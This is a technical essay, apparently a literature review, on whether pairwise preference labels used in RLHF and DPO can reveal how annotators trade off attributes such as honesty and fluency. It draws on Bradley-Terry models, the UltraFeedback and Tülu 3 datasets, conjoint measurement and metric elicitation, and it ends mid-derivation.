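# Why pairwise preference comparisons may underdetermine multi-attribute human judgement in alignment training

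## What does a pairwise preference label record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it after training the model to predict text and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. For most of these judgements, an annotator (a person, or another language model standing in for one) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice, called a pairwise label, contains the prompt, the two answers and a mark on the winner.

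People weigh several attributes, such as honesty, instruction following and fluency, when they judge an answer. An answer can do well on one and badly on another. Critics of pairwise labels argue that a list of winners and losers does not show how a person trades these attributes off, and that a model trained on such a list may trade them off in a way no annotator intended.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

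Many prompts have no correct answer to check against. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and no fact settles which is better. Someone who could not write a good poem can still choose between two. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, gives this gap between judging and writing as the reason for collecting preferences. People also often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A comparison draws on their criteria without requiring them to state them.

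Scoring each answer separately instead of comparing them is harder than it looks, because a 4 is meaningful only if the annotator keeps to one standard from the first answer to the last. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on evaluating dialogue systems, argues for comparisons on these grounds, and later measurements mostly support them. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures finished a page of comparisons about six seconds faster than a page of ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that comparisons were quicker and that raters agreed with one another more when making them. *QuRating* (2024) found a similar advantage with a model as the annotator. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged the writing style of a small set of documents, its judgements correlated with human ones at 0.79 (Kendall's tau,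 on which 1 is perfect agreement) when it compared documents in pairs, and at 0.61 when it graded them singly from 1 to 10.

Comparisons also have weaknesses. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, even choosing between two answers requires a firm grasp of the subject. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, found that side-by-side comparison amplifies small differences in tone and style. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the order annotators gave when they scored pairs of answers side by side with the order from scores given to each answer alone. The two were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, which the paper attributes to annotators attending to different attributes in the two settings. If so, the format of the question influences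 which attributes count. Raters do seem to agree more when they compare answers, but they are agreeing only about which answer wins, and they can do so for different reasons.

### From the annotator's screen to the model

Annotation screens offer different response options. By Lambert's account, Anthropic's early research used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena offered a button for ties. Almost everyone then reduces these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, and stores any finer ratings separately.

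In the classic form of RLHF, developers use these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it gives the probability of the recorded choice as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

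Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all labels of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

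The predicted probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability and loss as scores of 102 and 101, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither. The formula also has no separate terms for honesty or fluency, so whatever the annotator noticed has to be represented by one number per answer. Lambert describes this as compressing a reward landscape with many dimensions into a single scalar function, and regards that as the best case.

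Reinforcement learning follows. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its objective, in the form that *Tulu 3* (2024) gives, is to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

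where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may diverge. The steps are simple. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, who used DPO to train a chat model of 7 billion parameters, compute the probability of each answer under the frozen model and under the model in training, put the four numbers into the formula, and update. The logarithm of the ratio, times $\beta$, does the work of the score. Again only a difference enters, so DPO takes from a label exactly what a Bradley–Terry reward model takes.

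Some developers train reward models on ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, lists Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B Reward and the open model ArmoRM as fitted to ratings by regression. It lists OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 3 as using Bradley–Terry models.

### One pair, and what its label omits

Suppose a user asks when a small town's bridge opened. One answer admits that the date is uncertain and suggests the county archive, but its sentences are clumsy and repetitive. The other reads well and gives the date as 1874, which the model invented. The annotator picks the honest answer, which adds one record to the training set showing that the honest answer was chosen over the fluent one.

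Say the annotator would have given the honest answer 5 out of 5 for honesty and 2 for fluency, and the fluent answer 1 and 5. The label contains none of these scores. Nor does it contain the attribute weights, the numbers that multiply the scores if overall quality is a weighted sum. With weights $w_h$ for honesty and $w_f$ for fluency, the choice implies

$$5w_h + 2w_f > 1w_h + 5w_f, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{w_h}{w_f} > \frac{3}{4}.$$

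That ratio is the annotator's trade-off rate, the number of fluency points they would give up for one point of honesty. It could be 0.8, meaning fluency matters slightly more to them than honesty, or it could be 50. Even this loose bound depends on the four attribute scores, which a developer who has only the label does not know.

The label also omits the reason for the choice. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates perceiving how the answers differ on each attribute from deciding how much each difference matters. A second annotator who picks the fluent answer may have noticed that 1874 was made up and not minded, or may not have noticed at all. The label is the same in both cases, though the first choice reflects the annotator's priorities and the second is a mistake that a fact-check would have caught.

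A pairwise label also leaves out how strong a preference is, since slight and strong preferences get the same label. How far a large number of labels can make up for this depends on assumptions about why people's choices vary. The label doesn't record indecision either, so an annotator who was torn and chose because the screen required an answer leaves the same record as one who never hesitated. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that these two choices may not deserve equal authority, because a person can find a comparison clear, important but hard to resolve because they feel conflicted, or too trivial to care about.

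A label also covers one answer at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only across a lot of text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as frequent in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. In two datasets with human raters, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, after a correction for length. The researchers conjecture that raters credit the phrase in a single answer because it looks careful, but that the labels cannot record how tiresome it becomes across a whole text. Their evidence is indirect, and one test went against the conjecture, since the phrase was no more common in the open model Tülu 3 8B after preference training than before.

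### Scores that exist and then disappear

Developers often discard attribute scores after paying to collect them, so annotators' limited time doesn't fully explain what pairwise labels leave out. Two widely used open datasets show how this happens.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. They had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving sixteen scores per prompt, with a written rationale for the scores. They showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt together so that its scoring would be consistent.

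Tunstall and colleagues reduced each set of sixteen scores to one labelled pair for DPO. They labelled the answer with the highest mean score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". They chose at random, rather than always using the worst answer, to add variety and make the task harder.

The Allen Institute for AI adapted the same procedure for its open model Tülu 3. According to *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on the same four attributes. The developers averaged each answer's ratings, labelled the answer with the highest mean as chosen, and picked the rejected answer at random from those with lower means. The final mixtures held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

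A plain average has a built-in trade-off rate, with one point of honesty worth exactly one point of helpfulness. The scores below, invented for the two answers about the bridge, show how much the result can depend on that rate.

| | Honest, clumsy answer | Fluent answer with invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 5 |
| Honesty | 5 | 1 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 1 |
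| Plain average | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Average with the first two attributes counted twice | 3.33 | 3.67 |

The honest answer wins under a plain average, but the fluent one wins if instruction following and helpfulness count twice. Either way, the dataset records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, not the rule used to choose between them.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each answer a set of attribute scores, a single overall score and a separate critique. The *Zephyr* paper says the answer with the highest mean score was chosen as the winner, but *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) says the released pairs were based on the highest overall score. In the model card for Notus, a model trained on a corrected version of the dataset, dvilasuero reports finding answers with the top overall score of 10 and a harshly negative critique.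 Switching to the mean of the attribute scores changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases. About 2,000 faulty records had been found by then, far too few to explain that many changes, so most of the changes must come from the two measures ranking the answers differently or breaking ties differently. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores, so some recorded wins are near-ties.

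*Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to look for the trade-off in the finished labels. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the recorded winner 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety judgements agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The labels' failure to track safety is unsurprising, since safety was not one of the four scored attributes, but it shows that "chosen" reflects one particular idea of quality.

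Anyone who has the original scores can recover some of the information that a pairwise label leaves out. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) use these scores to sort pairs by the attribute on which the chosen answer leads by the most, and they discard pairs in which it leads on no attribute. They could not have done either with the chosen–rejected pairs alone.

### The argument, step by step

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, and underdetermined if different values would fit that data equally well. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true and annotators compare the two bridge answers again and again. If the honest one wins 73% of the time, its score is higher by 1. The difference between the scores is therefore identified; their absolute level is underdetermined, but nothing in training depends on it. Other gaps matter more. *What Does Disagreement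 Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices identify the overall direction of preference on a question, but that no finite number of them can identify certain distinctions about what lies behind it.

The case against relying on pairwise labels alone applies the same idea to trade-offs:

1. People judge answers on several attributes, and in some pairs the attributes conflict.
2. A model in use will meet conflicts unlike those in its training pairs. To settle them as the annotators would, it needs to have learned their trade-off rates.
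3. A pairwise label records the order of two answers and nothing about the attributes behind it.
4. Many different trade-off rates produce the same order on the pairs that annotators actually see.
5. Reward models and DPO fit that order alone. Where several trade-off rates fit equally well, something other than the annotators' judgement, such as the accidental mix of pairs in the dataset, decides between them.
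6. So training on pairwise labels alone may leave the trade-off rates underdetermined, and the model may resolve conflicts in ways its annotators would reject.

This problem is distinct from the better-known one of disagreement between people. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A reward model that does not distinguish between users must either serve only the majority or spread the dissatisfaction across both groups. Their remedy is to tag each label with an anonymous rater identity and adapt the reward model to the individual. But the six steps above would hold even if one person had labelled every pair, and a rater tag does not record which attribute decided the choice.

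The third step is close to a definition, and critics and defenders of pairwise labels can both accept it. The second is easier to dispute. It assumes that people have stable trade-off rates to be learned, and a developer who wants only to predict verdicts on pairs much like the training pairs may not need to know those rates. But the argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and the bridge example supports that step less than it seems to. One choice showed only that the rate was above 0.75. A second pair, in which the honest answer was even clumsier, might have put an upper limit of 2 on the rate, and a well-chosen series of pairs could keep narrowing the range from both ends.

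## When can pairwise choices reveal how someone trades attributes off?

Economists and market researchers have long inferred people's trade-offs from their choices alone. A commuter who takes a slower train to save £10 reveals something about how much they value their time, and an observer who sees enough such choices can estimate that value in pounds. If the method works for trains, critics of pairwise labels need to explain why it should fail for answers written by a language model. This is the most serious objection to their argument, and it is correct under the right conditions.

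### Two sets of weights that fit the same three labels

Take three attributes in the order honesty, instruction following, fluency. For any pair of answers, let $d$ list how far the first is ahead of the second on each attribute, and let $w$ list the attribute weights. If overall quality is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(w \cdot d), \qquad w \cdot d = w_h d_h + w_i d_i + w_f d_f,$$

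where $w \cdot d$ is the first answer's overall lead. Suppose an annotator has labelled three pairs, and that the differences, winner minus loser, are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 1). In the second pair, for instance, the winner was two points better on honesty and on instruction following but one point worse on fluency. Two very different sets of weights fit all three choices. The last row of the table adds a fourth pair that the annotator has not seen.

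| Difference | Lead with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Chance of winning | Lead with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 73% | 1.0 | 73% |
| (2, 2, −1) | 1.7 | 85% | 0.5 | 62% |
| (−1, 2, 1) | 0.1 | 52% | 0.9 | 71% |
| (2, 0, −1) | 1.1 | 75% | −0.1 | 48% |

A point of honesty is worth six points of fluency under the first, honesty-heavy weights and 0.4 points under the second, fluency-heavy weights. Both sets of weights score the recorded winner higher in the first three pairs, but they produce different winners in the fourth, where one answer is two points more honest and one point less fluent. A developer with only the first three labels has no basis for choosing between the two sets of weights.

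If the annotator always picked the answer with the higher weighted score, more labels on the same three pairs would not help, because both sets of weights give the same winners. Only a new pair, such as the fourth, could distinguish the two sets.

The Bradley–Terry model, however, assumes that people's choices vary, and that they vary more when the options are closely matched. The second pair's winner should then be chosen 85% of the time under the honesty-heavy weights and 62% under the fluency-heavy ones. After 100 independent labels on that pair, a developer who used 75 wins as the cutoff would mistake one set of weights for the other less than 1% of the time.

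With enough labels, the win rates determine the weights completely. Inverting the logistic function turns win rates of 73%, 85% and 52% into leads of about 1.0, 1.7 and 0.1, which gives three equations in three unknowns. Doubling the first lead and subtracting the second leaves $3w_f = 0.3$, so fluency has a weight of 0.1. The other two weights must add up to 0.9, and the third lead requires honesty's weight to be twice that of instruction following. The only solution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

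Winner-loser labels can reveal trade-offs even if nobody labels the same pair twice. If the same weights govern every choice, a label on a new pair with known differences is as useful as a repeat. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that when the true reward is linear, the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model converges. They also show that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail, and that using a deliberately pessimistic estimate works better if the comparisons cover the relevant cases.

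### When two attributes always move together

Now drop the third pair. In the two that remain, honesty and instruction following differ by the same amount, first by 1 and then by 2. Call that shared amount $m$. The lead is

$$w_h m + w_i m + w_f d_f = (w_h + w_i)\,m + w_f d_f,$$

so the two weights enter only through their sum. The weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) all predict win rates of 73% and 85%, and no number of further labels on pairs like these could separate them. Yet on the pair we dropped they predict 52%, 73% and 31%. A model that had learned any of the three would look equally good on its training data.

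The differences form the rows of a matrix $D$, one row per pair, and the leads are $Dw$. In general, the weights are identified exactly when the rank of $D$ equals the number of attributes, which means that the differences span attribute space. If the rank is lower, some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Dv = 0$, so replacing $w$ with $w + v$ leaves every pair's lead unchanged. In the example, $v$ is any non-zero multiple of (1, −1, 0), which moves weight between honesty and instruction following.

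Checking attributes two at a time is not enough to verify this. If the difference in fluency always equalled the sum of the other two differences, the rank would be two instead of three, even if no two of the differences were proportional.

The same condition appears in work on language models. *DIAL* (2026) calibrates language-model judges with a small number of human comparisons, which must have rank $d$ to fix $d$ directions of preference. That takes at least $d$ comparisons, though they need not include every item. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) analyses DPO, where the model's parameters take the place of the weights. It restricts the analysis to the directions that the available comparisons span, because the comparisons cannot identify the rest.

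Perfect lockstep is an extreme case. More often, two attributes would move together in most pairs and differently in a few. The weights are then identified in principle, but only those few pairs provide information about how the sum of the weights divides between the two attributes. If two responses differ by the same amount in honesty as in instruction following in 99 pairs out of 100, only about 1,000 of 100,000 labels help separate the two weights.

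### Deriving scales from an ordering

The calculation so far assumed that honesty already had a numerical score and that choices followed a logistic curve, so the numbers may have come from those assumptions. The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives conditions under which numerical scores can be derived from an ordering alone.

The theory grew out of a dispute about measurement in psychology. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, recount that a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. Physicists can add lengths by laying rods end to end, but the commission's majority saw no comparable operation for sensations. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that no such operation is necessary, and R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved it in 1964 with weaker assumptions.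 If a person can order combinations of two attributes, and the ordering meets certain conditions, it yields a numerical scale for each attribute.

The construction uses one attribute as a measuring rod for the other. For honesty and fluency it would go as follows:

1. Start from an answer with honesty $h_0$ and fluency $f_0$, and pick a somewhat better level of fluency, $f_1$. The step from $f_0$ to $f_1$ is the rod.
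2. Find the level of honesty $h_1$ at which the person thinks $(h_1, f_0)$ exactly as good as $(h_0, f_1)$. The step from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is then worth one rod.
3. Find the level $h_2$ at which $(h_2, f_0)$ is exactly as good as $(h_1, f_1)$. The step from $h_1$ to $h_2$ is also worth one rod.
4. Continue in the same way, and number the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

These levels are equally spaced in their value to the person, even if they looked unevenly spaced on an earlier rating scale. Measuring fluency against one step of honesty gives a matching scale for fluency, and the two scales together give the trade-off rate. The person only has to judge whether one combination is better than, worse than, or as good as another. The zero points and the common unit are arbitrary, but they don't affect the trade-off rate.

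Narens and Luce list conditions that guarantee such a scale. The ordering must be complete and consistent, so that if one answer beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. It must also satisfy independence, meaning that the order of two levels of honesty does not depend on the level of fluency that accompanies them. An annotator who values honesty in a fluent answer but is indifferent to it in a disfluent one violates independence. The third condition, the Thomsen condition, lets common terms cancel as they do in addition. If $(a, r)$ is as good as $(c, q)$ and $(c, p)$ is as good as $(b, r)$, then $(a, p)$ must be as good as $(b, q)$. The last two conditions are that some level of an attribute always makes one answer exactly as good as another, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another.

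Researchers can also use conjoint measurement to check whether any weighted sum describes someone's judgement, because the person's ordering can fail these tests. If the Thomsen condition fails, no scales for the two attributes will produce sums that match the ordering.

Pairwise labels on chatbot answers fit this procedure poorly, though, because it needs exact ties, which a forced choice between two answers does not record. It also needs answers that can be adjusted in steps as fine as required. Psychologists built such sequences for loudness in the 1970s by setting a tone's intensity with a dial, but nothing comparable exists for honesty. If an attribute is rated from 1 to 5, the level needed for a tie will often be missing, and several numerical scales may then fit the same ordering. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when the scale is still unique if each attribute has finitely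 many levels. The axioms also assume that an annotator always answers the same question the same way.

### Designing the choices in advance

Conjoint analysis is a related survey method that uses statistical estimates where the theory requires exact matches. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) defines it as a family of methods in which respondents choose repeatedly between systematically varied alternatives, and lists uses in marketing, economics, political science and public health. The analyst estimates a "part-worth" for each attribute, which is how much it contributes to an option's attractiveness. According to *ConjointNet* (2025), the most common form infers part-worths from choices instead of ratings or rankings. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a large dataset in which respondents chose between four online shops with different delivery terms and one physical shop, across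 thousands of products.

The word "systematically" matters in the definition because faster delivery usually costs more in real shops, which makes it hard to separate the effects of price and speed in purchase records. A survey designer can separate them by including slow, expensive options and fast, cheap ones, even if no shop would sell them. The design ensures that the differences between options span every attribute before anyone answers. The attributes also don't need to be measured, because the designer wrote them on the card.

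Measuring these trade-offs takes effort because the number of possible options grows quickly as attributes are added. Three attributes with five levels each give 125 options and 7,750 possible pairs, and six such attributes give 15,625 options. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) reports that early studies asked people to rate so many complete profiles that they grew tired and their answers became unreliable. Later methods adapt the questions to each respondent, or use hierarchical Bayesian estimation to get better estimates for individuals from a few answers each. *Agentic Economic Modeling* estimates that a typical study of one product still takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks.

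Applying this to alignment would mean writing answers with specified scores, such as honesty 4, instruction following 3 and fluency 2. Attributes are harder to vary separately in text than on a product card. A researcher can change a delivery price without changing the delivery speed, but rewriting an answer to admit uncertainty tends to add qualifications, which an annotator may count against its fluency.

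Han and colleagues propose a more modest change. They describe the common practice as sampling a few answers per prompt from the starting model, then labelling one pair or all the pairs. Because answers are cheap and human labels are expensive, they would instead generate more answers and pay for labels on only the most informative pairs. They choose these pairs by computing an information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons would estimate the parameters that matter for the final model. In experiments with film reviews and with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, their method got more from each label than common ways of picking pairs did.

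That is evidence that the choice of pairs matters, but their method is not designed to reveal the trade-off between named attributes. The information matrix describes the model's parameters and does not isolate honesty. The method can also select only from answers in the pool, and a larger pool will not help if the starting model never writes a clumsy but candid answer.

### Letting each answer decide the next question

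*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that chooses each question based on the previous answers, whereas a survey designer fixes the questions beforehand. In the paper's example, a doctor will use a program to diagnose cancer. The program can be right by flagging patients who have the disease or by clearing those who do not, and beyond a certain point, doing more of one means doing less of the other. The doctor gives each some weight but may be unable to state the weights. Metric elicitation finds them by asking which of two programs the doctor prefers.

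The best achievable programs lie along a curve from one that flags everybody to one that flags nobody. Under mild assumptions, each program between those ends is the best choice for exactly one ratio of weights. If the doctor judges by a weighted sum, the programs' value to them rises along the curve to a single peak and then falls, so the method can find the doctor's ratio by finding the peak.

The search divides the range of possible ratios into four equal parts, asks the doctor for four comparisons between programs at the dividing points, discards half the range and repeats. Expressed as an angle, the range starts as a quarter of a circle, and narrowing it to 0.02 radians (about one degree) takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can improve on that rate. They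 also show that if the doctor answers wrongly only when two programs are nearly equal in value, the error in the weights stays bounded and grows with the square root of the margin within which mistakes happen.

In a first test with artificial data and simulated doctors, the search recovered eight sets of weights to within 0.01. It did worse on real data, failing to get within 0.02 radians for 79% of the simulated weights on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and for more than half on a dataset of 19,020 cases. With a looser tolerance of 0.11 radians, it failed for 0% to 7% of the weights on the larger dataset and 7% to 43% on the smaller one, depending on a setting of the underlying model. A finite dataset supports only a limited range of programs, and the search got stuck at the closest one available. These tests also used simulated doctors, so they don't show whether a real doctor would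 answer consistently.

Hiranandani and colleagues extend the method to measures that are ratios of weighted sums, such as the widely used F-measure. In one case on the larger dataset, the true weights in the numerator were 0.60 and 0.40, but the search returned 0.16 and 0.84. Even so, the recovered measure was close to a constant multiple of the true one across the programs they checked. When the formula is more flexible than a plain weighted sum, badly wrong weights can therefore still predict someone's choices well.

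Metric elicitation shows most clearly that asking "which of these two is better?" can be an efficient way to learn how someone makes trade-offs. It is efficient because the questioner knows how each program scores on both counts and can produce the next program on demand. Neither condition holds when someone labels a fixed set of chatbot answers.

### Comparisons that nobody designed

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, ask what an observer can learn from someone's decisions without asking any questions. In their example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss the doctor assigns to treating someone unnecessarily and $1 - c$ the loss from missing a real heart attack. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. If that probability is always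 0 or 1, every value of $c$ leads to the same decisions, so the observer learns nothing about $c$. The observer learns about $c$ from decisions in doubtful cases. The number of decisions needed is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the desired precision and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are.

When one answer is better on every attribute, as in the pair (1, 1, 1), any positive weights predict the same winner, so a single pairwise label gives no information about trade-offs. A dataset could contain many such pairs and very few that help identify the weights.

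Laidlaw and Russell's observer has an advantage over a questioner because the observer sees people act, and they may choose differently when someone describes the options to them. But the observer must know the probability of a heart attack in each case, just as a developer would have to know each answer's attribute scores.

A result by Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, comes closer to alignment training because it combines several objectives with noisy comparisons. An AI agent's behaviour earns a list of returns, one for each of $d$ objectives. A person compares two behaviours and chooses between them by a weighted sum, with logistic noise. The admissible weights form a set of directions $C$, shaped like a cone. Cherukuri and Lala call this set Pareto-identifiable if some estimate $\hat{C}$ satisfies

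$$\sup_{w \in \hat{C}}\ \inf_{w' \in C} \angle(w, w') \le \epsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, given a number of comparisons on the order of $d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. In words, every direction in the estimate lies within a small angle $\epsilon$ of some true one. The name refers to Pareto-optimal behaviour, which no available alternative matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Maximising a sum with positive weights always leads to behaviour of this kind, and the weights determine which.

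Under their theorem, the condition holds if the differences between the compared returns are bounded in size and span all $d$ dimensions. This is the rank condition again, with an estimate of how many labels are needed. Doubling the number of attributes about doubles the number of labels, and halving the error about quadruples it. The proof treats the problem as ordinary logistic regression, and its constant depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their true values. When two attributes nearly always move together, the fit hardly worsens, so the number of labels required becomes very large.

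The paper claims slightly more than the theorem proves. It describes recovering a hidden list of rewards, but the procedure takes the returns on each objective as given and estimates only their weights. The definition is also one-sided, because an estimate containing a single correct direction would satisfy it even if the true set were much wider.

Cherukuri and Lala tried the method on a simulated thermostat that balances energy use against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 for energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. A point of comfort was therefore worth 2.3 points of energy efficiency under the true weights and 3.3 under the estimated ones, which is about 40% too high, though they describe the result as high fidelity. They also report cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree and equals 1 when they match exactly. Even random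 weights score well on this measure when all the weights are positive, and here they scored 0.943, compared with 0.994 for their method and 0.991 for plain logistic regression.

The three results imply very different numbers of labels. Ignoring constants, a precision of 0.01 requires about 7 steps for a search with chosen questions and noise-free answers, about 100 cases for an observer of noise-free decisions, and about 10,000 comparisons for a fit to noisy data. The papers measure error differently, so these figures are only a rough guide, but choosing the questions clearly reduces the amount of labelling substantially.

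### The conditions, and what alignment datasets lack

For pairwise labels to reveal a person's attribute weights, five things have to be true together:

1. The developer can measure how the two answers in each pair differ on each attribute.
2. The attributes vary independently enough for the differences to satisfy the rank condition.
3. The same weights govern every choice.
4. The statistical model is right about how people waver.
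5. There are enough labels for the precision required.

The third and fourth assumptions are about people. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people use the same weights in every choice. If the weights shift, the fitted weights will be an average that may describe none of the choices.

The fourth condition matters more than it appears to. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each answer a mean score and a noise level. It proves that pairwise labels alone cannot determine these values, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless here because it doesn't change the ratios between weights. Noise that varies from pair to pair is more damaging. In the worked example, suppose the fluency-heavy weights are the true ones, but annotators judge the second pair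 with 3.4 times less noise than the model assumes and the third with nine times more. The winning answers are then chosen 85% and 52% of the time, exactly as the honesty-heavy weights predict, so a developer who assumed constant noise would infer the wrong weights with great confidence.

Ordinary alignment datasets usually have enough labels to estimate the weights, at least for a handful of attributes. If the two responses' scores on each attribute differ by about one point on average, these differences vary independently, and the choices are close, 10,000 labels would give each weight a standard error of about 0.02. The larger open datasets have many times more pairs than that.

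Pairwise labels do not meet the first condition because they come without attribute scores. A developer can add scores later, for example with the method in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026). A language model compares items and cites the features on which they differ, and a statistical model turns these citations into a score per item. Diagnostics flag the features whose scores the evidence does not determine. Any errors in the scores will carry over into the weights the developer estimates.

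Preference datasets built from attribute scores do not necessarily show how people trade attributes off. For Zephyr and Tülu 3, developers picked the winner by averaging the attribute scores a model gave each response. A regression on those labels would recover roughly equal weights, which reflect the developers' formula rather than how any person trades honesty against helpfulness.

A reward model reads the answers themselves, so it may be able to learn which are honest and which are fluent without explicit scores for either. The lack of scores mainly prevents developers from checking what the model has learned. But the second condition must still hold across the model's internal features, which may number in the thousands. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that in this setting a fitted model supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.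 If honesty and instruction following rose and fell together in every training pair, a reward model could reward either one and fit the labels equally well.

The usual way of collecting preference data does not ensure that attributes vary independently, because nobody arranges for honesty to change while fluency stays the same. Some datasets may contain enough independent variation anyway, but developers cannot tell whether theirs does unless they have measured the attributes.

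## Can comparisons show how much an improvement matters?

Trade-offs also arise between prompts. Suppose a developer can stop a model from inventing dates or make its thank-you letters read better, but can't do both. Annotators comparing answers to each prompt prefer the true date and the better letter, but their labels don't show which improvement matters more. Two papers from 2025 prove that, without this information, no training method can reliably find the best model.

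### Why improvements compete

If a model could give the best available answer to every prompt, developers would need to know only which answer is best. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order leaves the same answer on top. This argument holds when a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

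Training is different because one set of parameters produces the answers to all prompts. A change that makes the model more careful about dates may also make its letters stiffer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model creates further trade-offs, since a large change in one kind of answer leaves less room for changes elsewhere. RLHF resolves these trade-offs by maximising the average score over prompts, which depends on the size of each change in score as well as its direction.

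### Two developers who give the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, start from a developer's preferences between whole models. They assume that the developer can rank any two models, and that the rankings are consistent and have no abrupt jumps. They also assume independence, which means that mixing each of two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change their order. One answer to a prompt is better than another if swapping it in, and changing nothing else, gives a model the developer prefers. All the preferences are one person's, so disagreement between people plays no part.

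These assumptions imply that the value of a model $\pi$ is a sum over prompts $x$ and answers $y$:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y),$$

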